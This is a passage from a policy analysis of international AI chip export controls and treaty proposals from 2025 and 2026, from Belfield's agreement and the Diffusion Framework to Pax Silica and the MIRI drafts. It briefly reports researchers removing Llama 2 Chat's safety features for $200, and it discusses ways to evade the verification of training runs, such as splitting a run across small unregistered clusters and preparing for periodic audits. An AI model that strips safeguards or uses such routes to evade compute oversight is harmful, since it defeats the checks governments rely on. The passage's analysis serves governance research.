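Belfield admits that any ban on chip sales encourages smuggling, the development of methods that need less compute, and new suppliers outside the group, but argues that the existing controls already create these incentives. He adds that smuggling was small in scale and that an independent Chinese supply chain was years or decades away.

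The first part of this reply overlooks that American controls have aimed mainly at China, whereas the agreement would cut off any state that failed inspection. A rich Gulf state that now buys chips legally might turn to smugglers or invest in a Chinese supplier if it failed. The fourth phase would therefore give more buyers a reason to evade the controls, although it would also give them a legal alternative, which Chinese buyers mostly lacked when Belfield wrote.

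Some dangerous work needs few chips. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, according to Sastry and colleagues. A hundred H100s running at 30 per cent of their top speed could perform that many in about 39 days. An agreement limited to large orders would not stop a state from buying a hundred chips and training a specialised model to design biological weapons.

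States can also obtain finished models instead of training their own. Sastry and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of the nuclear comparison. A country that knows how a bomb works still needs uranium to build one, but a country with a copy of a model's weights does not need to repeat the computing that went into training it. They describe researchers who used $200 and one chip to remove the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, a freely available model. O'Keefe's plan would have controlled the export of dangerous weights as well as chips. Belfield proposes security rules for developers, which can prevent the theft of weights but do not help once a company has published them.

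### An order with two classes

Critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty object that it unfairly divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not. Belfield expects critics to make the same objection to his agreement and to call it arrogant overreach. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent restrictions imposed because they did not yet have effective rules for frontier AI.

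His agreement would be fairer than the treaty in one respect. The treaty's list of nuclear-weapon states is closed, while any state could qualify to import chips by meeting the agency's standards. A supplier that broke those standards would at least be in formal breach.

States would not have an equal role in writing and applying the rules, because the agency would begin among American allies and adopt standards developed by their safety institutes. Belfield does not propose a voting rule or an appeal for a state that disputes a finding. Importers would have no guaranteed say in the standards they must meet to buy chips. Allowing appeals to a panel chosen partly by importing states would partly address this, but it would also make it harder for suppliers to act quickly against a dangerous project.

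The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers peaceful nuclear technology and disarmament talks to states that forgo nuclear weapons. The agency's duty to promote access to AI resembles the offer of technology, but the agreement has no equivalent of the disarmament talks, since the suppliers would not commit to slowing their own frontier development. Belfield leaves open what poorer countries could bargain with, though he suggests that rich countries may need their cooperation because AI misuse anywhere could threaten everyone.

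Passing inspection would also do little for a state that could not afford the chips. Participants in a workshop described in *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) complained that high capital costs and export restrictions together shut the Global South and smaller nations out of AI. The agreement could lift the restrictions for a compliant state but not lower the costs. A country that needs a few hundred chips for its universities would probably stay below any limit on large quantities, so the inspection rule would mainly affect wealthy newcomers such as the Gulf states.

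If the agreement and the joint AI project went ahead together, states that complied would have the right to buy chips, but not an equal chance of getting the best ones. In the project's later stages, manufacturers might sell each new generation of chips first, or exclusively, to the project. The project would train a frontier model on these chips, move on to the next generation, and then sell or transfer the older chips to licensed companies and public bodies in the participating countries. A state that had passed every inspection but was outside the project might wait years for chips that the allies already had. Belfield expects the United States to make the project's main decisions, while the allies would mostly be consulted.

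### China outside the agency

Belfield sees advantages in including China. If every major AI developer followed the same rules, none could gain by ignoring them, and he does not want democratic states to hold back while others carry on. But he thinks an agency of American allies is more likely because relations between Washington and Beijing are hostile, China objects to the American chip controls, and the United States and its allies fear that Chinese inspectors or officials would use the agency to spy. An agency without China could also use the existing controls, since its members already run them.

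China could still take part in the wider AI summits, which Belfield describes as having two tracks. One includes China and many other countries and helps them reach a shared understanding of the risks. The other consists mainly of American allies and produces more detailed agreements. The allies would write the rules governing access to chips.

He concedes that China may see the agreement as another hostile act, but thinks this is not entirely fair. He says the existing controls cut China off from advanced chips whatever it does, whereas the agreement would let the allies relax the ban if they could verify China's assurances. He also argues that the controls have bipartisan support in the US and will continue for the foreseeable future, so critics should compare his plan with them rather than with free trade.

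The comparison has since become less favourable to his plan, because Washington decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed how officials review applications to export certain chips. A Chinese company that can buy a fairly advanced chip by paying more has less reason to ask its government to admit inspectors. To make inspections worthwhile, the agreement would have to offer newer chips or a more reliable supply.

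In the fourth phase, a state must take part in the agency before it can import large numbers of chips, but Belfield expects the agency to leave China out. For China to qualify, the members would have to admit it or create a way to inspect non-members. Belfield provides for neither, and no rule obliges the members to accept a Chinese application.

Their motives might also prevent it. Belfield writes that both the joint AI project and the Secure Chips Agreement would "continue and deepen the current situation", in which restrictions keep China from competing at the frontier. That aim conflicts with a promise to sell China frontier chips once it proves that its developers are careful. The Chinese government would have good reason to doubt the promise unless the allies set out in advance which inspections would be enough and which chips China could then buy.

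A condition closer to the wording of Article III might let China qualify for imports sooner. Members could sell chips for one Chinese data centre and have inspectors check only how its operators used them, without first judging all AI development in the country. Both sides could try this on a small scale and stop if it failed. The allies would still have to accept that the inspected chips could free China's own chips for uninspected work.

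## Governments' own versions, 2025–2026: tiered licences, withdrawn rules and supply-chain pacts

Belfield's plan requires supplier governments to make chip sales depend on the buyer's conduct. The United States had already issued such a rule in January 2025 and drafted another in early 2026, but it withdrew both. It then brought its partners, including chip suppliers and large buyers, into non-binding joint declarations on supply chains, which contain almost nothing about AI safety.

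### The Diffusion Framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before President Biden left office. Earlier American chip controls had focused on China and on countries through which chips might reach it. The Diffusion Framework extended the licence requirement to the whole world, then relaxed it according to where the buyer was based:

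| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Britain, Germany | No cap, and usually no licence |
| Most other countries | India, Singapore, Israel, Poland, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country up to the end of 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under an American arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran | Officials would normally refuse |

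Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year per buyer, did not count towards a country's cap. The cap was also less strict than it looked, since 50,000 H100s can complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 78 days.

A company could avoid the cap by qualifying as a trusted data-centre operator, officially a "validated end user". Operators based in the United States or one of the 18 partners could then build abroad, within fixed proportions, without a licence for each shipment. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them. Operators based in the middle group could also apply, and could have built up about 320,000 H100-equivalents in a country by the end of 2027.

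Trusted operators had to meet the cybersecurity standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its sensitive data. They also had to guard their sites, vet their staff, limit their dependence on Chinese suppliers and report regularly on their chips. A middle-group country could double its cap to about 100,000 H100-equivalents by aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy.

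Allen and Goldston explain that the framework also put model weights on the American control list for the first time and extended the foreign direct product rule to them. The control applied to unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a company that trained such a model abroad on American chips might have needed a US licence to send it to another country.

The rules for trusted operators came close to conditional access, because a company that met published conditions could buy far more chips than one that did not. But the conditions were meant to prevent theft, smuggling and use by China. Operators did not have to make their customers test models for dangerous capabilities, assess the risks of a training run or stop a run that went wrong. The framework also did not restrict how American developers trained models at home, and the US government alone decided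 who qualified.

Sorting countries into groups drew immediate objections. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners, so a cloud company could have built freely in Germany but would have faced a cap in Poland. Two European commissioners responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and the Polish government also protested. Nvidia attacked the rule, and Microsoft warned that countries in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers.

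On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. It said the rule burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to "second-tier status". Since the framework never operated, nobody knows how many operators would have met its conditions. Restricted countries and the companies that wanted to sell to them objected to the framework, while partners with unlimited access had little reason to complain.

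### Deals with the Gulf

The Trump administration turned to agreements with individual countries. In the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, it approved 35,000 GB300 chips each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain. Each company's chips could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about six weeks at 30 per cent of top speed.

According to *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Shanghai's Fudan University, the Emirates agreed in return to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and promised to invest about 1.4 trillion dollars in American energy and AI projects over ten years. G42 runs the American chips in a "Regulated Technology Environment", where it screens staff, logs activity and controls access under the guidance of both governments. It also plans a "common operating picture", a system that would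 continuously show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes a pilot that gives American partners a live view and tracks every workload cryptographically.

This goes further than Fist and Grunewald's proposed chip registry, which would have recorded owners and locations but not workloads. It also shows that a rich importer may accept close monitoring to get chips. After a March 2026 meeting, the two governments confirmed that the Emirates would keep its access "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The monitoring checks that users are authorised, but an authorised user could still train a dangerous model. G42 hopes that other Pax Silica countries will copy its system. If they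 do, a safety agency could later use the same records to find large training runs, provided the host country and the company let it see them.

### The draft rule of 2026

On 5 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Bureau of Industry and Security was considering a new worldwide rule. Under the Diffusion Framework, a buyer's access had depended mainly on its country. The draft made the size of the order the main test. Fudan University, drawing on reports by Bloomberg, Reuters and Axios, describes three levels:

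| Size of order | Condition |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 GB300s | A limited exemption from the full licensing process |
| 1,000 to 200,000 | Approval from the US government before applying for an export licence |
| More than 200,000 for one entity | Security assurances from the host government, and matching investment in American AI |

A GB300 does about 2.5 times as much 16-bit computation as an H100. At 30 per cent of top speed, 1,000 GB300s would need more than four years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, while 200,000 would need about eight days. The lower threshold of 1,000 chips was a sensible place to start closer checks, since smaller clusters would take too long to complete such a run. The upper threshold of 200,000 makes more sense as a way to identify projects so large that their owners could afford to invest in the United States. It was far too high to single out runs of 10^26 FLOP,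 which about 17,000 chips could finish in 90 days.

Fudan University expected the middle level to be intrusive. Applicants might have had to disclose their business model, their customers and the design of their AI models, and American officials might have claimed a right to inspect foreign data centres and read their logs. It warned that European and South-East Asian countries would host data centres that functioned as American "enclaves". These details are partly guesses based on existing export rules. The objection would apply to safety inspections as well, and a host country may refuse an American inspector but accept an international one who asks the same questions.

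Close allies would have faced conditions too. Nscale, a British company, planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300 chips. Saif Khan, a former security official in the Biden administration, said the rule could help limit the spread of the technology. But he objected to worldwide licence requirements, which raised the concern that the Trump administration wanted bargaining power over allies rather than security.

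The White House was also divided. One official told Axios that the draft did not reflect what President Trump had said about export controls, and another called it a very early set of ideas. By 13 March the government's website showed that the Bureau had withdrawn the rule from review by other departments without explanation. On 16 March the Commerce Department opened an export promotion programme, inviting groups of American companies to propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications for foreign customers. The government would still choose which groups to support, but its main aim was now to increase exports.

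The reported draft did not cover testing models or controlling dangerous training runs. Disclosing a model's design would have given officials some of the information needed for such checks, but they planned to use it to keep chips away from military users and Chinese companies. The investment condition could have worked against safety, because a government that had paid heavily for access would expect its chips even if an inspector found problems.

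### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress wanted tighter controls than the administration did. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, ten months after its introduction. Its main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would take effect within a year of enactment. Covered chips exported to any country would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show, as far as practicable, whether someone has diverted them illegally.

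The mechanism can be separate from the chip. The Commerce Department could choose internet-based location checks or settle for "periodic" audits in the buyer's data centre. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal training, points out that periodic audits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The criticism is sound, since Fist and Grunewald's sampling also depended on surprise. Regulations could fix this by requiring random checks at short notice.

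The chip industry has opposed the bill, but Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who backs it, that the tracking was technically feasible, according to a November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* report summarised by Newsroom America. If so, the industry's commercial interest is a bigger obstacle than the technology.

Two other bills have advanced alongside it. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, much as it can block arms sales. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking machines. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that supporters moved in July 2026 to put three China-focused export control measures into the annual defence bill. That bill passes almost every year, so legislators often attach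 measures that might fail alone.

By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators were still working on the Chip Security Act in mid-November. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). His backing improved their chances, but none of the three measures was yet law.

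The Chip Security Act would put in place much of what Belfield wanted in his first three phases, but under American law alone. The MATCH Act would go further in imposing American policy on allies. Neither bill would give partner governments a vote on the rules their companies must follow.

### Pax Silica

The State Department took a more cooperative approach with Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. The United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore signed its declaration on 12 December 2025 (Azernews, *U.S., S. Korea, other partners sign 'Pax Silica' declaration*, 2025). Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined later. The Netherlands and Germany followed in June 2026, and the European Commission signed for the whole EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica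 declaration*, 2026).

By then the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. It included all the main chip suppliers and several of the largest buyers. On membership alone, it could serve as the basis for an agreement like Belfield's. It even includes India, which is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* imposes much weaker obligations than its membership would suggest. Its signatories "intend" to strengthen security cooperation, "seek" to build trusted data centres and "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. They recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their own policies on sensitive technology. The declaration has no common list of controlled goods, no inspector and no penalty. It does not define a trusted partner, so a country that lost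 access to chips could not show that it had met the criteria.

The declaration contains little on AI safety beyond a remark that "trustworthy systems" are essential to security and prosperity. In June 2026 the group moved further away from safety rules. On the sidelines of its second summit, 35 economies signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which supports "pro-innovation regulation" and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". It mentions "secure and trusted" AI but sets no standard for either. Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, told the summit that governments should not approach AI mainly through restriction. In The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026), he described the dangers as threats to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

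Bean reports that critics call Pax Silica non-binding and unfocused, and notes that Canada and Mexico are absent. He still considers it the best available group for securing AI supply chains, but found few concrete results by mid-2026. One project, Pax Pass, could eventually help to control chips. Starting in Panama, it would speed up customs for approved shippers and use cryptography to verify cargo. If it worked for AI chips, it could track them for part of the journey from factory to data centre, though customs records would not show what happened after delivery.

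### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 some members agreed on a further text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The State Department lists ten governments: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* count of nine, which omitted Singapore.

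Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories want to protect two categories of assets. The first is sensitive technology, such as chips, software, materials and know-how, whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile power military, intelligence or economic advantages. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and data systems. Five proposed working groups would cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

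A common description could become the basis for a common control list, which would go further than what the American, Dutch and Japanese governments published in 2023. For now, the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026), and any concrete measure will need further decisions by the governments. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) adds that the declaration leaves open how the signatories will carry out their commitments.

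The State Department's announcement refers to an emerging era of "Super Intelligence", but the dangers it lists are theft, disruption, coercion and hostile control. It does not mention the risk of an AI system escaping its developer's control. The working group on security and resilience could take up that risk but is not required to.

The Netherlands and Taiwan, both important suppliers, were not among the original signatories. Without the Netherlands, the group has no control over ASML's machines. Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to InternetUA's *Дев'ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the *Financial Times* report.

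The declaration does not mention China, but China's official press took it as aimed at China. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the group an "exclusive small circle" and argued that a few countries could not set the limits of AI governance for everyone. Beijing would at first see a safety agreement that grew out of this group the same way.

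### What allies can do under their own laws

Even a binding agreement would need national laws to carry it out. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a poor channel, and not only because Russia can block new listings. Allen and Goldston add that a new listing can take up to three years, and that the founding document rules out measures directed against any state or group of states. They examined what allied governments could do outside it as of early 2025:

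| American power | Allied equivalent |
|---|---|
| Require licences for listed goods | Yes. The Netherlands used Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation for chipmaking machines, and Japan used a law of 1949 |
| Name companies that need special licences | None in the EU's export controls, limited lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Control unlisted goods because of their use | Mostly for weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
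| Stop citizens from helping foreign chipmakers | Not through export controls, though South Korea and Taiwan have other laws |
| Control foreign-made goods based on domestic technology | No meaningful equivalent |

Allies could therefore license AI chips and chipmaking machines without waiting for Wassenaar. Making those licences depend on AI safety would be new. Article 9 allows controls for reasons of public security or human rights, and a government could plausibly argue that an uninspected frontier project threatens public security, but no ally has yet used the article this way. Refusing a single reckless developer would be harder because EU countries would have to use sanctions law to target it.

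Control over foreign-made goods matters because companies can move production abroad. When Japan tightened licensing for certain chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies legally kept up the supply by shifting production to subsidiaries inside South Korea. A Dutch or Japanese safety condition could fail in the same way unless the United States enforced it with its own rules on foreign-made goods. The allies would then depend on American law to carry out their agreement, and Washington could enforce it selectively.

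Allen and Goldston also stress that a lack of legal power is only part of the problem. The Japanese and Dutch governments already had the laws they needed in 2022, but their controls took effect only in July and September 2023. Chinese companies used the delay to stockpile equipment. China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan. In December 2024, the United States put more pressure on South Korea by extending its rules to high-bandwidth memory made there, while leaving open an exemption if Seoul adopted equivalent controls.

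### Allied consent and safety terms

Pax Silica grew from seven signatories to more than two dozen in about six months partly because joining required little, so its size is weak evidence that members would accept binding conditions on chip sales. The Diffusion Framework did impose conditions, and governments in the middle group objected to being ranked below others. They might have accepted the same security rules more readily if the rules had applied to every country, or if they had helped write them. No American rule has tested this, because Washington wrote each one alone.

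American policy also changed too quickly for partners to rely on it. Within 14 months the US government issued a global licensing rule, abandoned it, made separate deals in the Gulf, and drafted and dropped another global rule. In June 2026, the month of the second Pax Silica summit, the Commerce Department made the American AI company Anthropic disable access to its newest models for all foreign nationals, fearing that the models could fall into the wrong hands. The order, as quoted by The National, covered foreigners "inside the US or outside", including citizens of every Pax Silica partner. The government was willing to restrict a frontier model it considered risky, but it did so by nationality, and a partner could not regain access by meeting a safety standard.

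Governments that fear Chinese theft already want data centres to guard model weights, check customers and account for their chips, and a safety regime also needs these measures. The security and resilience working group could write common standards for them without mentioning loss of control. Compulsory tests before release, or limits on training, would be much harder to add to the existing pacts because they would fall mainly on American companies and contradict the preference for light regulation that 35 economies had just endorsed.

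## 2025: treaty drafts that make China a founding member or go straight to a global body

O'Keefe and Belfield both built their clubs around America's allies and left China's place for later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) instead proposes a draft under which the United States and China would found the regime together and run it jointly, and other states would join them.

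The authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they believe developers are not on track to make it safe before building it. They therefore propose that members of the agreement stop training frontier models, perhaps for decades, and use their AI chips mainly to run existing models. The earlier plans would have let Trager's certified states and Belfield's compliant importers keep training frontier models if they followed the rules.

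### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. It could act only if all members agreed. Beneath it, a Coalition Technical Body would collect chip registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director-general could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The founders could admit other states to the council, and each new member would gain a veto. Scher and colleagues expect a small council to respond faster.

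The veto protects each founder from the other, and neither would be likely to join without it, but it could also protect a founder that cheats. The council approves challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspected sites), so the draft's wording appears to let either founder block a visit to its own territory. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having both countries gather evidence independently, through their intelligence services and through inspectors posted in each other's declared data centres.

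The allied suppliers would lose influence. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make equipment, materials and memory that the regime depends on, but the draft does not guarantee them seats. Taiwan's position is more difficult because China is very unlikely to accept it as a member state. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States, and they suggest a similar arrangement for chips. That arrangement would have to treat Taiwan as a member for trade, since the draft sets a presumption against selling chipmaking machines to non-members and TSMC could not expand without those machines.

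*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* goes straight to a global body. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence. Many of the draft's articles closely match those of the MIRI agreement, but it would create an International Superintelligence Agency with a council of 15. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the treaty's members would elect the other ten. Most decisions would need only a majority, and no country would have a veto. Eight council members could therefore send inspectors to a suspected site in China or the United States, up to 20 times a year in each country, and the host would have to admit them within 24 hours. These inspections would be harder to block, but the two leading AI powers would have to accept that other states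 could outvote them.

### What the limits would stop

The MIRI agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, which is a low limit. GPT-4 took about 20 times that much compute, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models, since many of their weights were already public, but nobody could train an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

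Before starting a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and a compute estimate. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The related treaty is more lenient and treats 30 days without a reply from the agency as approval, unless the agency asks for more time. Neither text would require permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP. The technical body could also authorise exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for runs large enough to be banned.

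Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they limit compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Better algorithms would quickly erode that limit, and the researchers cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had earlier taken 2.7 × 10^25, which is more than GPT-4 used. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required about sevenfold, according to the source of the threefold estimate.

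The draft therefore restricts research as well as training. Members would ban work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on faster AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Inspectors would check that approved runs used only techniques on an agreed list, interview researchers, and rely on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. They admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. The research ban would also be much harder to verify than the limit on training, because an algorithm can stay in somebody's head, while chips show up in sales records and draw power.

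### How to find a thousand chips

A simple calculation shows how small a forbidden project could be. Suppose that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 1,000 would reach the limit in about a month:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

Scher and colleagues expect a quicker run because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast on an H100, and a cluster working at half its top speed. On those assumptions, the same 1,000 chips would need less than 12 days. Since the draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, inspectors should plan for the shorter time. The table gives both times, the power the chips alone would draw, and the date by which Scher and colleagues want governments to have registered all clusters of at least that size.

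| H100s in the cluster | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 4 × 10^14 a second | Time by the authors' assumptions | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 29 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 9.5 months | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

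Intelligence services could probably find clusters of 10,000 chips from their size, heat and power supply. Scher and colleagues are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect that those below 100 may be quite difficult to find. They rate satellite images as only somewhat useful at 1,000 chips and do not count on electricity monitoring, since a 0.7-megawatt load is hard to pick out among ordinary industrial users. Detection at this size would depend on comparing manufacturers' sales records with owners' declarations, questioning the technicians who build data centres, watching the black market and paying attention to whistleblowers.

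Sales records are least useful for finding smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. One per cent of the lower figure would be enough for a cluster of 1,000 chips. Chinese authorities might find most of the smuggled chips if they tried, but American officials would have to trust that they had made the effort.

The deadlines mostly fall just before the smallest clusters in each size range could finish a forbidden run, so they come too late for larger clusters in the same range. For example, governments would have until day 10 to register a cluster of 9,000 chips, which could finish a run in little more than a day. The authors hope to reduce this danger by having states track the biggest sites before the agreement takes effect. The timetable also conflicts with the agreement itself, which gives each member 120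 days to find, list and consolidate every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. By the authors' schedule, the smallest of these would take two years.

The draft sets the limit at 16 H100 chips because that many cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own more. Breaking the ban with only 16 would also take two years. Every larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, while owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

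Quarterly registers are too slow to catch a 12-day training run, so the draft also requires continuous monitoring of how the declared chips are used. Shavit's random sampling would be expensive for runs this small. Scher and colleagues would instead station inspectors at the sites, backed by cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also require cables that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

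Slow cables between groups of chips may not prevent large training runs for long. By early 2025, researchers at DeepMind had trained models across separate groups of chips using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, with comparable results. A developer that could do this at scale might spread a run over 63 groups of 16 chips, each small enough to escape registration. Linking the groups would break the agreement, but inspectors would first have to find them. The draft therefore bans research on such methods and limits the total memory of an unmonitored group.

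### Chips for members, machines by consent

Members would place every AI chip factory under monitoring, which would follow the chips from the production of memory and logic chips to installation in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also cap annual chip production so that no member could stockpile enough to race ahead after leaving the treaty.

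Article VI of the related treaty, which the MIRI agreement follows closely, sets different terms for different sales:

| Sale | Default |
|---|---|
| AI chips to a member | Approval, with tracking |
| Chipmaking machines to a member | None, officials assess the risk that the buyer will divert them or leave |
| AI chips or chipmaking machines to a non-member | Refusal |

The distinction between chips and machines comes from how long each remains useful. An AI chip typically stays in service for only a few years, so a member that bought chips and then left would soon fall behind. A factory can produce chips for many years. The notes on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website describe the case the authors fear most, in which a country joins, builds its own chip industry with imported equipment and then withdraws. By then the other members could no longer deny it chips.

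The MIRI agreement adds that the Executive Council must unanimously approve each sale of chipmaking machines. As a founding member, China could therefore buy Nvidia's chips fairly freely, while the United States could still block its purchases of Dutch lithography machines. But the rule applies to sales between any members and within a single member country, so China could block ASML from supplying a new Intel factory in the United States or a Samsung factory in South Korea. American negotiators would probably demand an exception for existing customers, and China would then ask why its own factories did not deserve one.

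Non-members would face wider restrictions than China does today. Selling them any chip made at 28 nanometres or finer would require authorisation, even if the chip had no special use in AI, like those in many phones. They could still rent AI chips in member countries under supervision, unless members decided to stop that too. The two drafts describe the right to own and make AI chips "without a protective response from other states" as an incentive to join. Under the related treaty, that response could, as a last resort, include sabotaging, seizing or bombing the hardware of anyone trying to build superintelligence.

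### A global council over national licensing

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, published in June 2025, proposes another global design, called a "Compute Pause Button". Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues wrote it through AI Safety Camp, a programme for volunteer research teams. The design is meant to let governments stop training above an agreed compute threshold before a dangerous system exists. The paper does not set the threshold, but it mentions 10^25 FLOP as a typical proposal for a first ceiling. An expert panel would lower the threshold when newer models needed less compute to match older ones on broad tests.

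Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a Global AI Oversight Council that would decide which chips need a licence, sort buyers into classes and set how many chips each class may receive. National export offices would then issue or refuse the licences. This is close to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but they add several features it lacks, including inspections of major buyers, a global register of chip production and binding obligations. They consider voluntary coordination useful only early on, because states and companies would gain too much by breaking a voluntary pause.

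The paper also proposes production quotas for chips. One model is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly limits on how much of a controlled drug manufacturers may produce, based on expected legitimate need. Another is OPEC, whose members coordinate their oil output. Chipmakers would need licences to produce above set amounts, and auditors would compare their records with factory output. Governments could raise or lower the quotas as they learned more about the risks, and a quota would slow buyers of every nationality at once.

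China's place in this global system is unclear. Al Ramiah and colleagues list its absence from Wassenaar among that arrangement's weaknesses. Yet they suggest that the G7, the OECD or the United Nations could convene the new council, and China is a member only of the United Nations. Their examples of countries that would share out the production quotas include the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China. If Chinese factories stayed outside the system, a quota would limit their competitors' output and help the Chinese factories win customers. The paper also gives no voting rule, so it is unclear who could overrule a national office that licensed a favoured buyer.

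The MIRI agreement would leave national governments with much less control than this design. Its technical body would have to approve every transfer of chips from a monitored cluster, even within one country, and foreign inspectors would monitor the chips afterwards. Governments would accept national licensing more easily because they already have the offices and laws for it, but it is also easier to abuse, as the disputed exceptions in the Nuclear Suppliers Group show.

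### The case for China as a founder

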